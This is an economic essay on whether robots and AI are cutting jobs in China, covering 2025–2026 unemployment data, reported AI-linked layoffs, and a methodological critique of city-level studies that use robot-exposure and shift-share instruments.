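Youth unemployment always rises in late summer, when graduates start looking for work. It peaked at 18.9% in August 2026, judging by the September figures in Now TV's *9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) covered this peak, but it at most tied the record, because the rate was also 18.9% in August 2025, according to Reuters' *China's youth jobless rate at 17.7 percent in September*. The September 2026 rate was 18.0%, slightly higher than the 17.7% of a year earlier. The rate for people aged 25 to 29 reached a new high of 7.7% in spring 2026, according to Jing Daily's *Unemployment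 spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads*, and then eased.

### How jobs can disappear without raising unemployment

Suppose 100 people in a city want to work and 5 of them are unemployed. Automation then eliminates three jobs. One of the three workers retires early, one returns to a village and one starts delivering meals. The labour force is now 98, with 5 people still unemployed. Losing 3 of the 95 original jobs has therefore raised the unemployment rate only from 5.0% to 5.1%, about as much as it fluctuates in an ordinary month.

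Giuntella and colleagues found that when a city's robot exposure rose by one standard deviation, the share of workers retiring early rose by 0.2 percentage points, about half the usual share of 0.4%. The entire increase was among workers aged 45 and over.

In October 2026, the unemployment rate was 4.9% for people from elsewhere and 4.8% for rural migrants, against 5.2% for people with a local hukou, according to Cailianshe's *国家统计局：就业形势总体稳定，城镇调查失业率下降* (2026). A rise in unemployment ought to hit migrants first if they have less secure jobs, but their rate may be lower because they take jobs that locals refuse and because some of those who fail to find work leave the city.

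The official number of migrant workers, which rose to 301.15 million in 2025 (China Daily, 2026), would not show such returns either. The National Bureau of Statistics also includes rural people who spend at least six months a year in non-farm work in their own township, so a welder who leaves Dongguan and takes a job in a shop near his parents' house is still counted.

More than 200 million Chinese people now do gig work, according to *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs*, a New York Times report published in The Star. The unemployment survey counts a laid-off programmer who drives passengers on Saturdays as employed. To detect shifts from lost jobs into gig work, researchers have to follow the same people over time or look at earnings and hours as well as jobs.

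### Foxconn and Zhejiang

Two figures for workers replaced by machines appear often in writing on China. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016, and the coastal province of Zhejiang replaced two million workers between 2013 and 2015. Giuntella and colleagues give both figures in their introduction. They cite a 2017 article in the magazine *The Diplomat* for Zhejiang and no separate source for Foxconn, and they don't explain how either number was obtained.

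Industrial robots alone cannot account for the Zhejiang figure of two million workers. China had about 340,000 industrial robots in 2016, so even if all of them had been in Zhejiang, each would have had to replace about six workers. Foxconn's figure of 400,000 jobs also exceeds the number of robots in the whole country. Both figures must include jobs replaced by simpler machinery, jobs that managers believed they would otherwise have had to fill, or both.

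Foxconn employs hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom stay for only a few months, so it can cut jobs quickly by hiring less. Even if both figures are correct, neither subtracts the people whom the same employers hired for other work in those years. Much like the forecasts, they measure the displacement effect at best, but for past years.

### Layoffs linked to AI in 2026

The reports from 2026 are smaller in scale but describe individual workers. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. He now makes short videos, which don't earn him a living. A company that makes educational animations laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters, and one of the others resigned to work for himself. Chan and Fu also write that Chinese tech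 giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI.

The Star describes a quality supervisor in Hangzhou whose employer replaced him with AI software, offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. In Beijing, a firm laid off a map data collector and the rest of his department after it adopted AI. A court and an arbitration panel found the dismissals unlawful.

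These cases show that Chinese firms do replace people with AI, but they are weak evidence of how many workers are replaced, because reporters look for such stories and nobody publishes a full list. Fei's account does not prove that AI was the reason for his dismissal, since the company might have been short of money. Such layoffs would also barely show up in national statistics. Well over 400 million people work in China's towns and cities, so more than 400,000 people would have to become unemployed to raise the surveyed unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

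The reasons firms give for dismissals can overstate or understate the role of AI. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. But since the rulings, a Chinese employer that names AI as the reason for a dismissal weakens its legal case, so companies will probably cite AI less often. A count based on stated reasons could therefore fall while actual replacement rises, which is a problem for the monitoring system in the State Council's October 2026 measures.

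Some workers lose income without being laid off. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in his industry had fallen by more than half. For now, he has extra work helping to train a translation model.

### Telling AI from weak demand

Even without AI, many people would have lost jobs because China's economy has been slowing and its housing slump has made households poorer. Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist and one of Peng's co-authors, told Yang in *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* that young people's difficulties were "mostly related to the current economic slowdown". In Yicai Global's *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*, he describes slower employment growth rather than rising unemployment.

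The simplest way to tell whether job losses come from automation or weak demand is to look at output. If a translation agency cuts half its translators and delivers half as many pages, it has lost customers, but if it delivers the same number of pages, machines or harder work have replaced the missing people. Prices also help, because weak demand tends to lower both prices and sales, while cheaper production lowers prices and raises sales.

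Chinese manufacturing in 2025 looks more like the second case, because output rose and most firms that changed their headcount cut staff. This doesn't show that AI or robots were the cause, since output per worker also rises when garment workshops close and battery plants open.

Services in November 2026 looked more like the first case, a shortage of customers. The National Bureau of Statistics put the indexes for new orders at 45.8, selling prices at 47.6 and employment at 46.5, all below 50. But these figures are averages across industries, and activity was shrinking in retail and property while growing fast in telecoms and banking. If banks were cutting staff while their business grew, that would be a sign of automation, but the published summary has no employment figures by industry.

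Comparing occupations helps separate the effects of AI from those of a recession. A recession should reduce hiring of both translators and receptionists, though not equally. AI should reduce hiring of translators much more, and the gap should open when translation software becomes good enough. Data by age are less useful because firms short of orders and firms buying AI both tend to stop recruiting beginners first, so record unemployment among people in their late twenties is consistent with either explanation. The monthly release does not give unemployment rates by occupation.

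Chan and Fu cite a finding by the market research firm IDC that the share of Chinese industrial firms using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Unemployment barely moved between 2025 and 2026, which is fair evidence that this adoption did not quickly destroy jobs on a large scale. It is only weak evidence against slower losses, because many of those firms had probably just begun to use the tools and the unemployment rate misses several of the ways people lose work.

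The two causes also reinforce each other. Firms that are short of orders try harder to cut costs, and Chan and Fu report that people who worry about losing their jobs spend less, which leaves other firms short of orders.

A stronger method is to compare firms that adopted robots or AI with similar firms in the same market that did not, because the slowdown affects both groups. But adopters may win orders from the other firms, and layoffs at those firms then make automation look better for jobs than it is. Comparisons of whole cities include some of those layoffs.

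## How studies compare cities, and what an early one found

Comparing cities helps separate the effect of robots from that of the national slowdown, because robots are used mainly in places that make cars and electronics. If jobs grow more slowly in those places than in otherwise similar ones, robots may be the reason. The comparison needs a robot count for each city, but the International Federation of Robotics counts robots only by country and industry.

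### Estimating how many robots a city has

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated the robots in each part of the United States from the industries that the area already had. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, adapted the method to China. Their measure is robot exposure, the number of robots per thousand workers that one would expect in a city, given its earlier mix of industries:

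robot exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000 × robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide)

The calculation uses the latest count of robots but always the number of workers in 2000. Here it is for two invented cities, one on the coast and one inland.

| Industry | Robots per 1,000 workers, nationwide | Share of jobs, coastal city | Adds to exposure | Share of jobs, inland city | Adds to exposure |
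|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 40 | 5% | 2.0 | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| Electronics | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Clothing | 0 | 5% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 75% | 0 | 78.5% | 0 |
| Robot exposure | | | 3.5 | | 0.3 |

The two cities have a similar share of workers in these three industries, but the coastal city's exposure is almost 12 times higher because its factories make things that robots are good at making.

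The shares date from 2000 because most of China's robots arrived after 2010. Present-day shares would already reflect the robots' effects on jobs. If robots cut jobs in car plants, the car industry's share of jobs would fall, and the worst-hit cities would appear less exposed than they were.

Exposure is a prediction of robot use, and the coastal city might have few robots, since firms in the same industry differ widely in how many they use. Those differences partly average out in a city with hundreds of factories, but not in a small city with one big plant.

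Industries also buy robots because they are growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract the robots an industry would need to keep pace with its output. Giuntella and Wang do not, but doing so would barely change their figures, because the amount subtracted is output growth multiplied by the initial number of robots, which was close to zero in China. Some of an electronics city's exposure therefore reflects growth in the electronics industry rather than a change in how it makes things.

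Giuntella and Wang report most results in standard deviations. If four cities have exposures of 0, 0, 2 and 2, the average is 1 and every city is 1 away from it, so the standard deviation is 1. (When the distances differ, it is the square root of the average squared distance.) This lets readers compare effects on different outcomes, such as jobs and strikes, but they can't tell how large an effect is without knowing the outcome's standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the change in cities' employment ratios is 6 percentage points, a fall of 0.35 standard deviations is about 2 points.

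### The European instrument

If sales of Chinese phones boom, electronics plants hire workers and buy robots. Cities with many of these plants then gain both jobs and robots, so a simple comparison of cities would suggest that the robots created the jobs.

To avoid this, Giuntella and Wang use an instrument, an outside source of variation that should affect Chinese jobs only through Chinese robots. They recalculate each city's exposure with the same job shares, but replace China's robot use with the average for nine European countries. A phone boom confined to China does not change how many robots Italian or Swedish factories buy, so if robots spread fastest in the same industries in China and Europe, the likely reason is that robots got better at the work those industries do.

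The estimate then has two parts. A city one standard deviation higher on the European measure was 0.654 standard deviations higher on the Chinese one. It also had a fall of 0.228 standard deviations in state-sector employment relative to population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of one full standard deviation of Chinese exposure:

−0.228 ÷ 0.654 = −0.35

The division is reliable only if the European and Chinese measures move closely together. The usual test of this gives a statistic of about 177, far above the 10 that economists often treat as a minimum.

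The instrument must also affect Chinese jobs only through China's own robots. A worldwide boom in demand for electronics, for example, would raise both robot purchases in Europe and hiring in Shenzhen, making robots look better for Chinese jobs than they are. Robots could also let European firms bring work home from China. Exposed Chinese cities would then lose jobs because of Europe's robots, but the estimate would wrongly attribute those losses to China's robots. Giuntella and Wang tested for factories leaving China by controlling for changes in foreign investment and in the output of foreign firms. The results changed little, and the fall in wages got slightly larger.

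### Too few industries

An instrument of this kind combines shares (the city's mix of industries) with shifts (the spread of robots in each industry). Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) explain in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* that it can work in two ways, and a researcher has to defend either the shares or the shifts.

A researcher who relies on the industry shares must argue that cities with many electronics jobs and cities with few would have developed alike without robots. Borusyak and colleagues don't find this plausible in robot studies because industry shares are "generic", meaning that they measure a city's exposure to anything that affects its industries. In China that includes the export boom after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the slump in world trade in 2009 and the later move of factories to Vietnam.

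The alternative is to defend the shifts by arguing that robots spread across industries much as if by lottery. A city's exposure to robots would then also be random, even if electronics cities differ from clothing cities in many ways. There must also be many industries, because with only a few, the ones that get robots may by chance be the ones that are growing for other reasons.

The robot data cover 19 industries, or 18 in Giuntella and Wang's study, because the Chinese census combined carmakers with makers of other vehicles. Some industries count for much more than others. Borusyak and colleagues recommend calculating an effective number of shifts, which is 1 divided by the sum of the industries' squared weights. Eighteen equally weighted industries would give 18. If one industry had half the weight and the other 17 shared the rest equally, the result would be less than 4.

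In the United States, the car industry's share of jobs explains 67% of the differences between areas in exposure to robots, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects for robots in other industries. In China, Giuntella and colleagues later found that the electronics industry has the largest weight. Comparing Chinese cities therefore largely means comparing places that make electronics with places that don't.

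The margins of error may also be too small. Giuntella and Wang calculate them as if each city were independent evidence, but an unexpected fall in phone sales affects all the phone-making cities at once. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), a US study with the same kind of instrument, gives the same warning about relying on a few industries. The problem may be modest. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no systematic difference when they recalculated their margins to allow for such links, and the main results of the later Chinese study also held after a correction.

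### What happened in 261 cities

Giuntella and Wang took data on employment, registered unemployment and wages from the official yearbooks of Chinese cities for 2000 and 2016. Across 261 prefecture-level cities, they related changes in these outcomes to changes in robot exposure. They controlled for conditions in 2000, including education, age, the share of migrants, the region and the shares of jobs in farming, manufacturing and construction. In effect, they compared cities with similar shares of factory jobs but different industries.

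The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure. The 95% range, calculated from the standard errors of the estimates, covers the effect sizes that are reasonably consistent with the data.

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% range | Estimate without Shenzhen and Dongguan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, relative to population | −0.11 SD | −0.48 to +0.26 | −0.04 SD |
| State-sector employment, relative to population | −0.35 SD | −0.74 to +0.04 | −0.35 SD |
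| Private employment, relative to population | +0.03 SD | −0.39 to +0.45 | +0.15 SD |
| Registered unemployment | +0.87 SD | +0.38 to +1.37 | +0.69 SD |
| Average wage in the state sector | −7.7% | −14% to −1% | −7.3% |

(SD = standard deviations of the outcome.)

Total employment is the closest of these measures to net labour demand, and the study found no significant effect on it. The range is wide enough to be consistent with either a substantial fall or a modest rise.

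The fall in the state sector is significant only at the 10% level, so if robots had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero in up to one study in ten. Most economists prefer a threshold of one in twenty. Giuntella and Wang suggest that robots affected this sector more because state-owned firms get more of the government's innovation subsidies. That is possible, but in the years around 2000 the government was also closing or selling many state firms. When a state factory becomes private, its workers move from one row of the table to another without losing their jobs. If such sales were more common in exposed cities, they would reduce state employment there but barely change the total, which is roughly what the table shows.

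The "state sector" in these yearbooks also includes foreign firms, which had about 5.5% of its jobs in 2000 and roughly 15% in 2016. A foreign-owned electronics plant that replaced its assemblers with robots would therefore appear in this category.

The wage result is statistically stronger, but it covers only the state sector because the yearbooks have no wages for private firms. It therefore leaves out many of the migrants on private assembly lines. The average wage can also fall because a firm keeps its lower-paid workers and lays off others.

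The unemployment result rests on the weakest data. Giuntella and Wang call their estimates "extremely large" and suspect that the data are part of the reason. They measure unemployment by dividing the number of people on the unemployment register by the city's registered population. The register largely missed migrants in this period. The registered population includes children and pensioners, so this ratio is not an unemployment rate in the usual sense.

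The effects were concentrated in cities where manufacturing had an above-median share of jobs in 2000. In those cities, one standard deviation more exposure lowered state employment by 0.30 standard deviations and wages by 8%, and raised registered unemployment by 0.66. The other half of the sample had no significant effects. We would expect this pattern if robots were the cause, but exposure also varies little among cities with few factories, so any effect there would be hard to detect.

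Giuntella and Wang also ran a placebo test, which checked whether cities' exposure to robots after 2000 was linked to their job growth in the 1990s. The later robots can't have affected earlier jobs, so a link would mean that exposed cities were already on a different path. They found no significant link. However, the standard error for state employment in that test was 0.32, almost as large as the effect of 0.35 that they report for the later period, so the test could have missed a difference in trends big enough to explain the whole result.

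In the wage test the estimate was +12.5%, also not significant. If anything, wages in exposed cities had been growing faster before robots were introduced, so earlier trends are unlikely to explain the later fall.

The simple comparison gave a fall of 0.20 standard deviations in state employment, and using European robots as an instrument gave a fall of 0.35. A boom in exposed cities could explain the difference, because it would hide some of the job losses in the simple comparison. Other city studies of the same period have reached different conclusions. Ma and colleagues, for example, found that prefectures with more robots had relatively higher employment.

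### Shenzhen, Dongguan and the missing migrants

Exposure rose by an average of 0.76 robots per thousand workers between 2000 and 2016. It rose by 5.5 in Shenzhen and 4.9 in Dongguan, the largest increases in the sample. These two cities also had the largest rises in employment relative to population, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that robots create jobs.

Giuntella and Wang argue that the two cities hide part of the damage done elsewhere, so they repeated the analysis without them. The estimate for state employment stayed at −0.35, but its standard error fell from 0.20 to 0.17, making it significant at the 5% level. The estimate for total employment moved closer to zero, from −0.11 to −0.04, so leaving out the two cities did not reveal a larger overall loss of jobs.

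Much of the rise in the two cities' employment ratios probably comes from how the yearbooks count people. They count all the jobs in a city, including those held by migrants, but only the residents whose hukou is registered there. Suppose a city has 1 million registered residents, half of whom work, and 500,000 migrants, all of whom work. The yearbook ratio is 1 million jobs to 1 million people, or 100%. If another 500,000 migrants arrive for new factory jobs, the ratio rises to 150%, even though registered residents are no more likely to have a job.

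The same flaw exaggerates losses. If robots lead 100,000 of the original migrants to leave, the yearbook ratio falls from 100% to 90%. The share of all people living in the city who have jobs falls much less, from 66.7% (1,000,000 of 1,500,000) to 64.3% (900,000 of 1,400,000).

The error can therefore hide job losses from robots in a city that kept drawing migrants for other reasons, or make the losses look larger than they were for the people who stayed in a city where robots drove migrants away. Giuntella and Wang tried to avoid the problem by using data on provinces, whose population figures include migrants. The results were in the same direction as those for cities and, if anything, larger. However, there are only 31 provinces, and a province such as Guangdong contains both Shenzhen and poor farming districts.

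### Fewer migrants and more strikes

Giuntella and Wang again used provinces to study migration, with data for 2010 and 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered migrants' share of a province's population by 0.13 standard deviations. The fall was 0.16 standard deviations for women and 0.10 for men, though the estimate for men was significant only at the 10% level. This fits the idea that fewer migrants come to a province when its factories stop hiring.

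The evidence is thin because it consists of two observations for each province. Many factories also moved inland between 2010 and 2015 to save on wages, which would have reduced migration to the coast, where robots were concentrated, whether or not robots had any effect.

The later study by Giuntella and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on migration by the individuals in its survey. Both findings can be right, because people already settled in a city may stay when robots arrive, while people in distant villages who would have moved there decide not to. A survey that follows the city's existing workers doesn't include those villagers.

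Giuntella and Wang measured strikes and protests using records from China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights organisation based in Hong Kong that collected reports of incidents, mostly from social media. The records contain about 8,000 incidents, rising from 184 in 2011 to 2,664 in 2016. One standard deviation more exposure raised the number of incidents per million workers by 0.29 standard deviations, a result significant only at the 10% level. Incidents about pay rose by 0.33 standard deviations and incidents about layoffs by 0.67.

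In manufacturing, the total rose by 0.54 and incidents about layoffs rose by 0.85. There was no significant effect in construction, which uses few robots. This contrast is the best reason to take the finding seriously, because better reporting or a general rise in workers' anger should have raised the count in construction too.

However, a protest recorded as layoff-related may have had nothing to do with robots. Giuntella and Wang classified an incident this way if the description of its cause contained words such as "layoff", "closure" or "relocation", so a protest at a factory that shut because its owner moved production to Vietnam would count. Many export factories in coastal provinces were under pressure in 2015, and exposure to robots was also rising rapidly in those provinces. The researchers allowed for differences between provinces in age, education and urban population, but a slump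 limited to export industries could still account for part of the link.

### Why city results don't add up to a national total

A comparison of cities measures how much worse or better the cities more exposed to robots did than the less exposed ones. It leaves out anything that affects every city equally, so even a perfect comparison would not show how many jobs China lost to robots.

Suppose the coastal city, with an exposure of 3.5, and the inland city, with 0.3, are the same size. Each unit of exposure cuts local jobs by 1%, while cheaper goods and higher incomes from automation add 2% to jobs in both cities. Employment then falls by 1.5% on the coast and rises by 1.7% inland. Dividing the gap of 3.2 percentage points by the 3.2-unit difference in exposure correctly gives a loss of 1% per unit, even though total employment in the two cities has risen by 0.1%.

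Without the shared gain, employment falls by 3.5% and 0.3%. The gap is still 3.2 percentage points, so the study again finds a loss of 1% per unit, but the country has now lost 1.9% of its jobs.

Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the shared effect would be in the intercept, the constant term of the equation. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) makes the general point that differences between units do not identify effects common to all of them. Adding more cities would not help, because the shared effect is the same in every one.

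Comparing cities misses effects that all of them share, so the comparison is too pessimistic if those effects are gains and too optimistic if they are losses, as when software removes the same clerical jobs from every city's banks.

Cheaper goods are the best-studied case. When robots make cars cheaper in one place, buyers everywhere benefit, and the profits go to shareholders who may live anywhere. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment relative to population by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with other areas. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops, restaurants and building firms, which lose customers when factory workers lose their pay.

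Acemoglu and Restrepo then used a model of trade between areas to include the benefits to other areas. Nationally, they estimate losses of 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42% in wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. Other work often presents these smaller numbers as local effects. Including the benefits to other areas almost halves the estimated loss, but the result depends on assumptions, such as that robots cut costs by 30% and that each does the work of three people. They advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones.

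One can't simply halve the Chinese estimates as well, because buyers abroad get more of the benefit from China's cheaper goods, leaving a smaller gain for other Chinese cities.

Competition between Chinese cities has the opposite effect. When a city more exposed to robots wins orders away from a less automated one, comparing the two makes the effect of robots look better than it is.

*Regional Data in Macroeconomics* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019) gives an example in which workers move freely between regions but their total number is fixed. When the government subsidises production in one region, that region gains workers and all the others lose a few. A comparison between regions finds a large effect on employment because workers have moved, but the national effect is zero.

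The same logic applies in reverse to robots. Suppose ten cities have 100 workers each, and robots reduce the demand for labour in one of them. Nine workers leave, and each finds a job in a different one of the other cities. The automated city has lost 9% of its workers and the others have gained 1%, so the comparison shows an effect of −10%, even though no one in the country is out of work. Comparing job counts therefore overstates job losses when workers move, provided that the people who leave find work elsewhere.

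If workers who lose their jobs to robots move to another city and don't find work there, comparing the cities' employment rates can understate the harm from automation. For example, two cities might each have 100 people, with 90 in work. If robots remove ten jobs from one city, and the ten people who held them move to the other, where there are no extra jobs, the automated city has 80 of 90 people in work, or 89%, and the other has 90 of 110, or 82%. The combined rate has fallen from 90% to 85%, but the automated city has the higher rate, so a researcher could conclude that robots raise employment.

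Giuntella and Wang's employment ratio behaves more like a job count, because its population figure never included the migrants who leave. If those migrants find jobs in less exposed cities, the ratio falls in one city and rises in another, and the study overstates the national loss. If they return to farms, the yearbooks record the lost job and no new one, so the study doesn't overstate the loss in this way, but the total leaves out their farm work.

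If robots lowered employment across the country, the government could also spend more or the central bank could cut interest rates, which would help cities with and without robots. Chodorow-Reich points out that national policy reacts to a national shock but not to a local one, so a comparison of regions leaves out its effect. Such a comparison would therefore overstate the jobs lost to robots nationwide.

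A regional estimate can set a limit on the national effect when all the effects on other regions go in the same direction. If robots in one city could only help other cities, the national job loss could not be larger than the city comparison implies. In China, robots in one city can help others by lowering prices and hurt them by drawing orders away from their firms, so the city estimates do not set such a limit.

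The shared effect has to come instead from a model with assumptions like those of Acemoglu and Restrepo or from national figures over time. National figures give one observation a year, or 17 from 2000 to 2016, a period that also included China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the global financial crisis.

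## City studies that find robots add jobs

Giuntella and Wang found that robots had no clear effect on total employment but reduced it in the state sector. Other studies of many of the same cities and years found that robots raised employment. Much of their evidence concerns migrants, whom the city yearbooks count as workers but not as residents.

### Which cities migrants choose

Wei, Zhang and Du (2020), in *How Robots Reshape Urban Labor Market*, asked whether migrants favour cities with more robots. They took 2,337 migrants from the 2012, 2014 and 2016 waves of the China Labor-force Dynamics Survey, a national household survey, and treated each as choosing from 90 to 103 cities. They then estimated how much each feature of a city, such as income per head, raises or lowers the chance that a migrant works there. They measured robots in each city with the usual exposure calculation, using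 the city's industries in 2008.

One more robot per 10,000 workers went with a 4.4% higher chance that a migrant chose the city, a relative increase that would turn a chance of 1 in 100 into 1.044 in 100. The estimate was about 13% with no controls, and it drops from 4.4% to 2.0% when the model also includes air pollution, house prices and the minimum wage. It might shrink further if researchers could measure everything else that makes a city attractive. Using robots in the five main countries that export them to China as an instrument raises the figure to 7.1%. But the instrument relies on the same industry shares, so it can't remove other advantages that car and electronics cities had in those years.

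The model also compares cities with one another, not with their own past. Giuntella and Wang found that migrants' share of the population fell in more exposed provinces between 2010 and 2015. Both results can be right, because Guangdong could have far more migrants than Gansu every year even as its lead shrinks. The survey counts anyone who has been away from home for at least six months, so a welder who moved to Dongguan in 2003, when it had hardly any robots, is counted as choosing it in 2012.

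The study leaves out people who never left their village or who have gone back. If robots halved the number of migrants in every city, each city would still have the same share of all migrants, and the estimate would not change. The study therefore provides evidence about where migrants go, but little about how many find work.

Wei, Zhang and Du also divided migrants by how routine their work was, based on survey answers about how much control people have over the content, pace and intensity of their work. They counted the third of occupations with the most control as non-routine, which left 69% of migrants in routine jobs. One more robot per 10,000 workers raised the chance of choosing a city by about 9.6% for non-routine workers and 5.9% for routine ones.

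Among men, people without a college education and people aged 31 to 45, routine workers gained less from robots than non-routine workers, and the gap was statistically clear in each group. Routine workers in all three groups were still more likely to choose cities with more robots, by 6 to 7% per extra robot. The gap was slightly wider among graduates than among everyone else, but the graduate sample was too small to rule out chance. The researchers conclude that low-skilled, middle-aged men in routine jobs are the most vulnerable to robots, but their estimates do not establish that these men gained least of all.

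### More jobs, or fewer jobless migrants

In *Are Robots Really Replacing Migrant Workers?*, Qi, Zhang and Xu address one of these problems by following each city over time. Using 2013 to 2018 data from a large government survey of migrants, they calculated the employment rate of rural migrants in each city and year, adjusted for age, sex, education and similar traits. They then related changes in that rate to changes in robot exposure, using 1,173 city-year observations.

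A one-standard-deviation increase in robots raised the migrant employment rate by 0.35 standard deviations. The rate averages about 85% and varies little between cities, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so the gain is about 0.9 points (95% range roughly 0.1 to 1.7).

Qi and colleagues attribute the gain to the productivity effect and to what they call job decomposition, in which a robot takes over the hard part of a complicated job and leaves a simple part that someone with little training can do. Checking circuit boards, for example, used to take technical knowledge, but with a robot on the line, a worker may only have to see whether the numbers on a display fall within a set range. Consistent with this explanation, robots raised the employment rate of low-skilled migrants more than twice as much as that of high-skilled ones. Average migrant pay fell by about 94 yuan,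 presumably a month, for each standard-deviation increase in robots, although that result is significant only at the 10% level.

A rise in one city's rate could also come from movement, if robots drew employed migrants away from other cities. Qi and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They kept only migrants who had moved within their own prefecture. The effect was about twice as large.
- They checked whether robots in one city changed the migrant employment rate in the rest of its province. It did not change.
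- They fitted a model that lets robots affect neighbouring cities, with three definitions of "neighbouring". None showed any harm.

From this they conclude that robots created jobs and did not simply move workers between regions.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *机器人应用对就业转移的影响*, give a reason to doubt that conclusion. Using a national household survey, they found that when robots spread in workers' home areas, people came back from jobs in other provinces. The effect was stronger for low- and middle-skilled workers, and weak for people returning from another city in the same province. So when Qi and colleagues checked the rest of the province, they were looking where Liu and Wang found little movement. Qi and colleagues' model of neighbouring cities does include cities in other provinces, but in the version based on distance, the margin of error is wide enough to hide an effect on other cities several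 times as large as the local one.

Migrants who go home are a bigger problem for the explanation that robots create jobs. Suppose 100 locals and 100 migrants want to work in a city. Robots eliminate ten jobs, five held by locals and five by migrants. The locals stay, but the five migrants return to their villages, and so do five other migrants who had been looking for work and now see less chance of finding it.

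| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Locals in work | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Migrants in work | 85 of 100 | 80 of 90 |
| Total jobs | 180 | 170 |
| Unemployment rate of locals | 5% | 10% |
| Employment rate of migrants | 85% | 89% |

The migrant employment rate has risen by four percentage points although the city has lost ten jobs. None of the three tests would detect this, because migrants who return to their villages drop out of the survey and do not lower the rate in any other city. Even migrants who moved within their own prefecture can return to their villages. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the employment rate, not the number of jobs.

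One of the study's results does favour job creation. Manufacturing's share of migrant jobs rose in cities with more robots. If robots had been pushing migrants out of factories, that share should have fallen, unless migrants were leaving other industries even faster. The study gives fair evidence that robots did not shut migrants out of factory work, but it can't show whether a city ended up with more or fewer migrants in work.

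### Unemployment in the same cities

Yan, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Applications, Urban Unemployment, and the Mitigating Effect of Trade Unions*, studied registered unemployment in Chinese cities from 2008 to 2022. When a city's robots doubled relative to other cities, its unemployment rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points; the average rate was 3.1%. When they used foreign robots as an instrumental variable, the estimated rise was about 0.24 points.

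Yan and colleagues measure robots almost exactly as Qi and colleagues do. Both calculate exposure from each city's industries in 2008 and use American robots as an instrument, so the robot data can't explain why one team finds good effects and the other bad ones. The results probably differ because the two studies count different people. The unemployment register has mostly covered locals, who stay and register when they lose a job, whereas the migrant survey covers only migrants who are still in the city. As the invented example shows, the same job losses can raise both figures.

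Yan and colleagues suggest another way for employment and unemployment to rise together, based on the work of the economist Michael Todaro. New jobs attract more people to a city than they can employ. If a city with 95 jobs and 100 workers adds five jobs and ten people arrive to look for work, 100 of 110 people are employed, and unemployment has risen from 5% to 9%. This is possible, but it fits the two sets of results less well because the unemployed newcomers would be migrants, few of whom are counted in the register. They would also lower the migrant employment rate, which Qi and colleagues found had risen.

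The registered rate also depends on who may register, and those rules became looser over these years. If richer coastal cities, which also had more robots, opened their registers sooner, their rates would have risen even with no more people out of work. To check their result, Yan and colleagues used the 2016 and 2018 China Labor-force Dynamics Survey, which asks people directly. Doubling the number of robots raised the chance of being unemployed by about 1.2 percentage points. This supports the direction of the main result, but the effect is ten times as large as the one in the registered data, which is hard to reconcile.

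Unemployment rose clearly in cities where a local hukou is hard to get, but the rise elsewhere was not statistically significant. In the individual data, the effect was larger for low-skilled workers, women, people over 35 and those outside the state sector. Without the years after 2020, the main estimate was about a third smaller and significant only at the 10% level, so the pandemic may account for part of the effect.

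The equation is also unclear. The paper lists a fixed effect for every combination of city and year, but with one observation per city per year, that would leave nothing to estimate. The label must mean something else, perhaps a trend for each city.

### Robots as a cushion when exports slow

Ma and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether robots protected jobs as growth in China's manufacturing exports fell from 30% in 2010 to -7% in 2016. They compared 296 prefectures over those years, using customs records to count the robots that firms in each had imported between 2000 and 2010. This is closer to a real count than the exposure calculation. It misses robots made in China, but domestic makers supplied few at the time.

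Their equation includes exports, robots and the two multiplied together. The product captures how much less employment falls in a prefecture with many robots when exports drop. To give a sense of its size, they compare a prefecture at the 75th percentile for robots with one at the 25th, which had none, and apply the average export shock of $61.42 per working-age person:

0.0017 × 61.42 × 1.484 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

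In words, when both places suffer an export shock of that size, the prefecture with more robots keeps an employment rate 0.16 points higher.

This finding measures how much robots cushion a trade shock, not their total effect on jobs. For example, robots could reduce a prefecture's employment by 0.50 points every year, and an export slump could reduce it by another 0.10. If a prefecture without robots lost nothing in a normal year and 0.26 points in the slump, robots would cushion the slump by 0.16 points, as in the study. But in the slump year, the prefecture with robots would lose 0.60 points in total, compared with 0.26 for the one without.

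Ma and colleagues also find that prefectures with more robots had better employment growth apart from the export shock, which is evidence against such a gloomy case. But that link could reflect other things early robot importers had in common. And if jobs depend less on exports where there are robots, they should fall less there when exports shrink but also rise less when exports grow, as exports did in several of these years.

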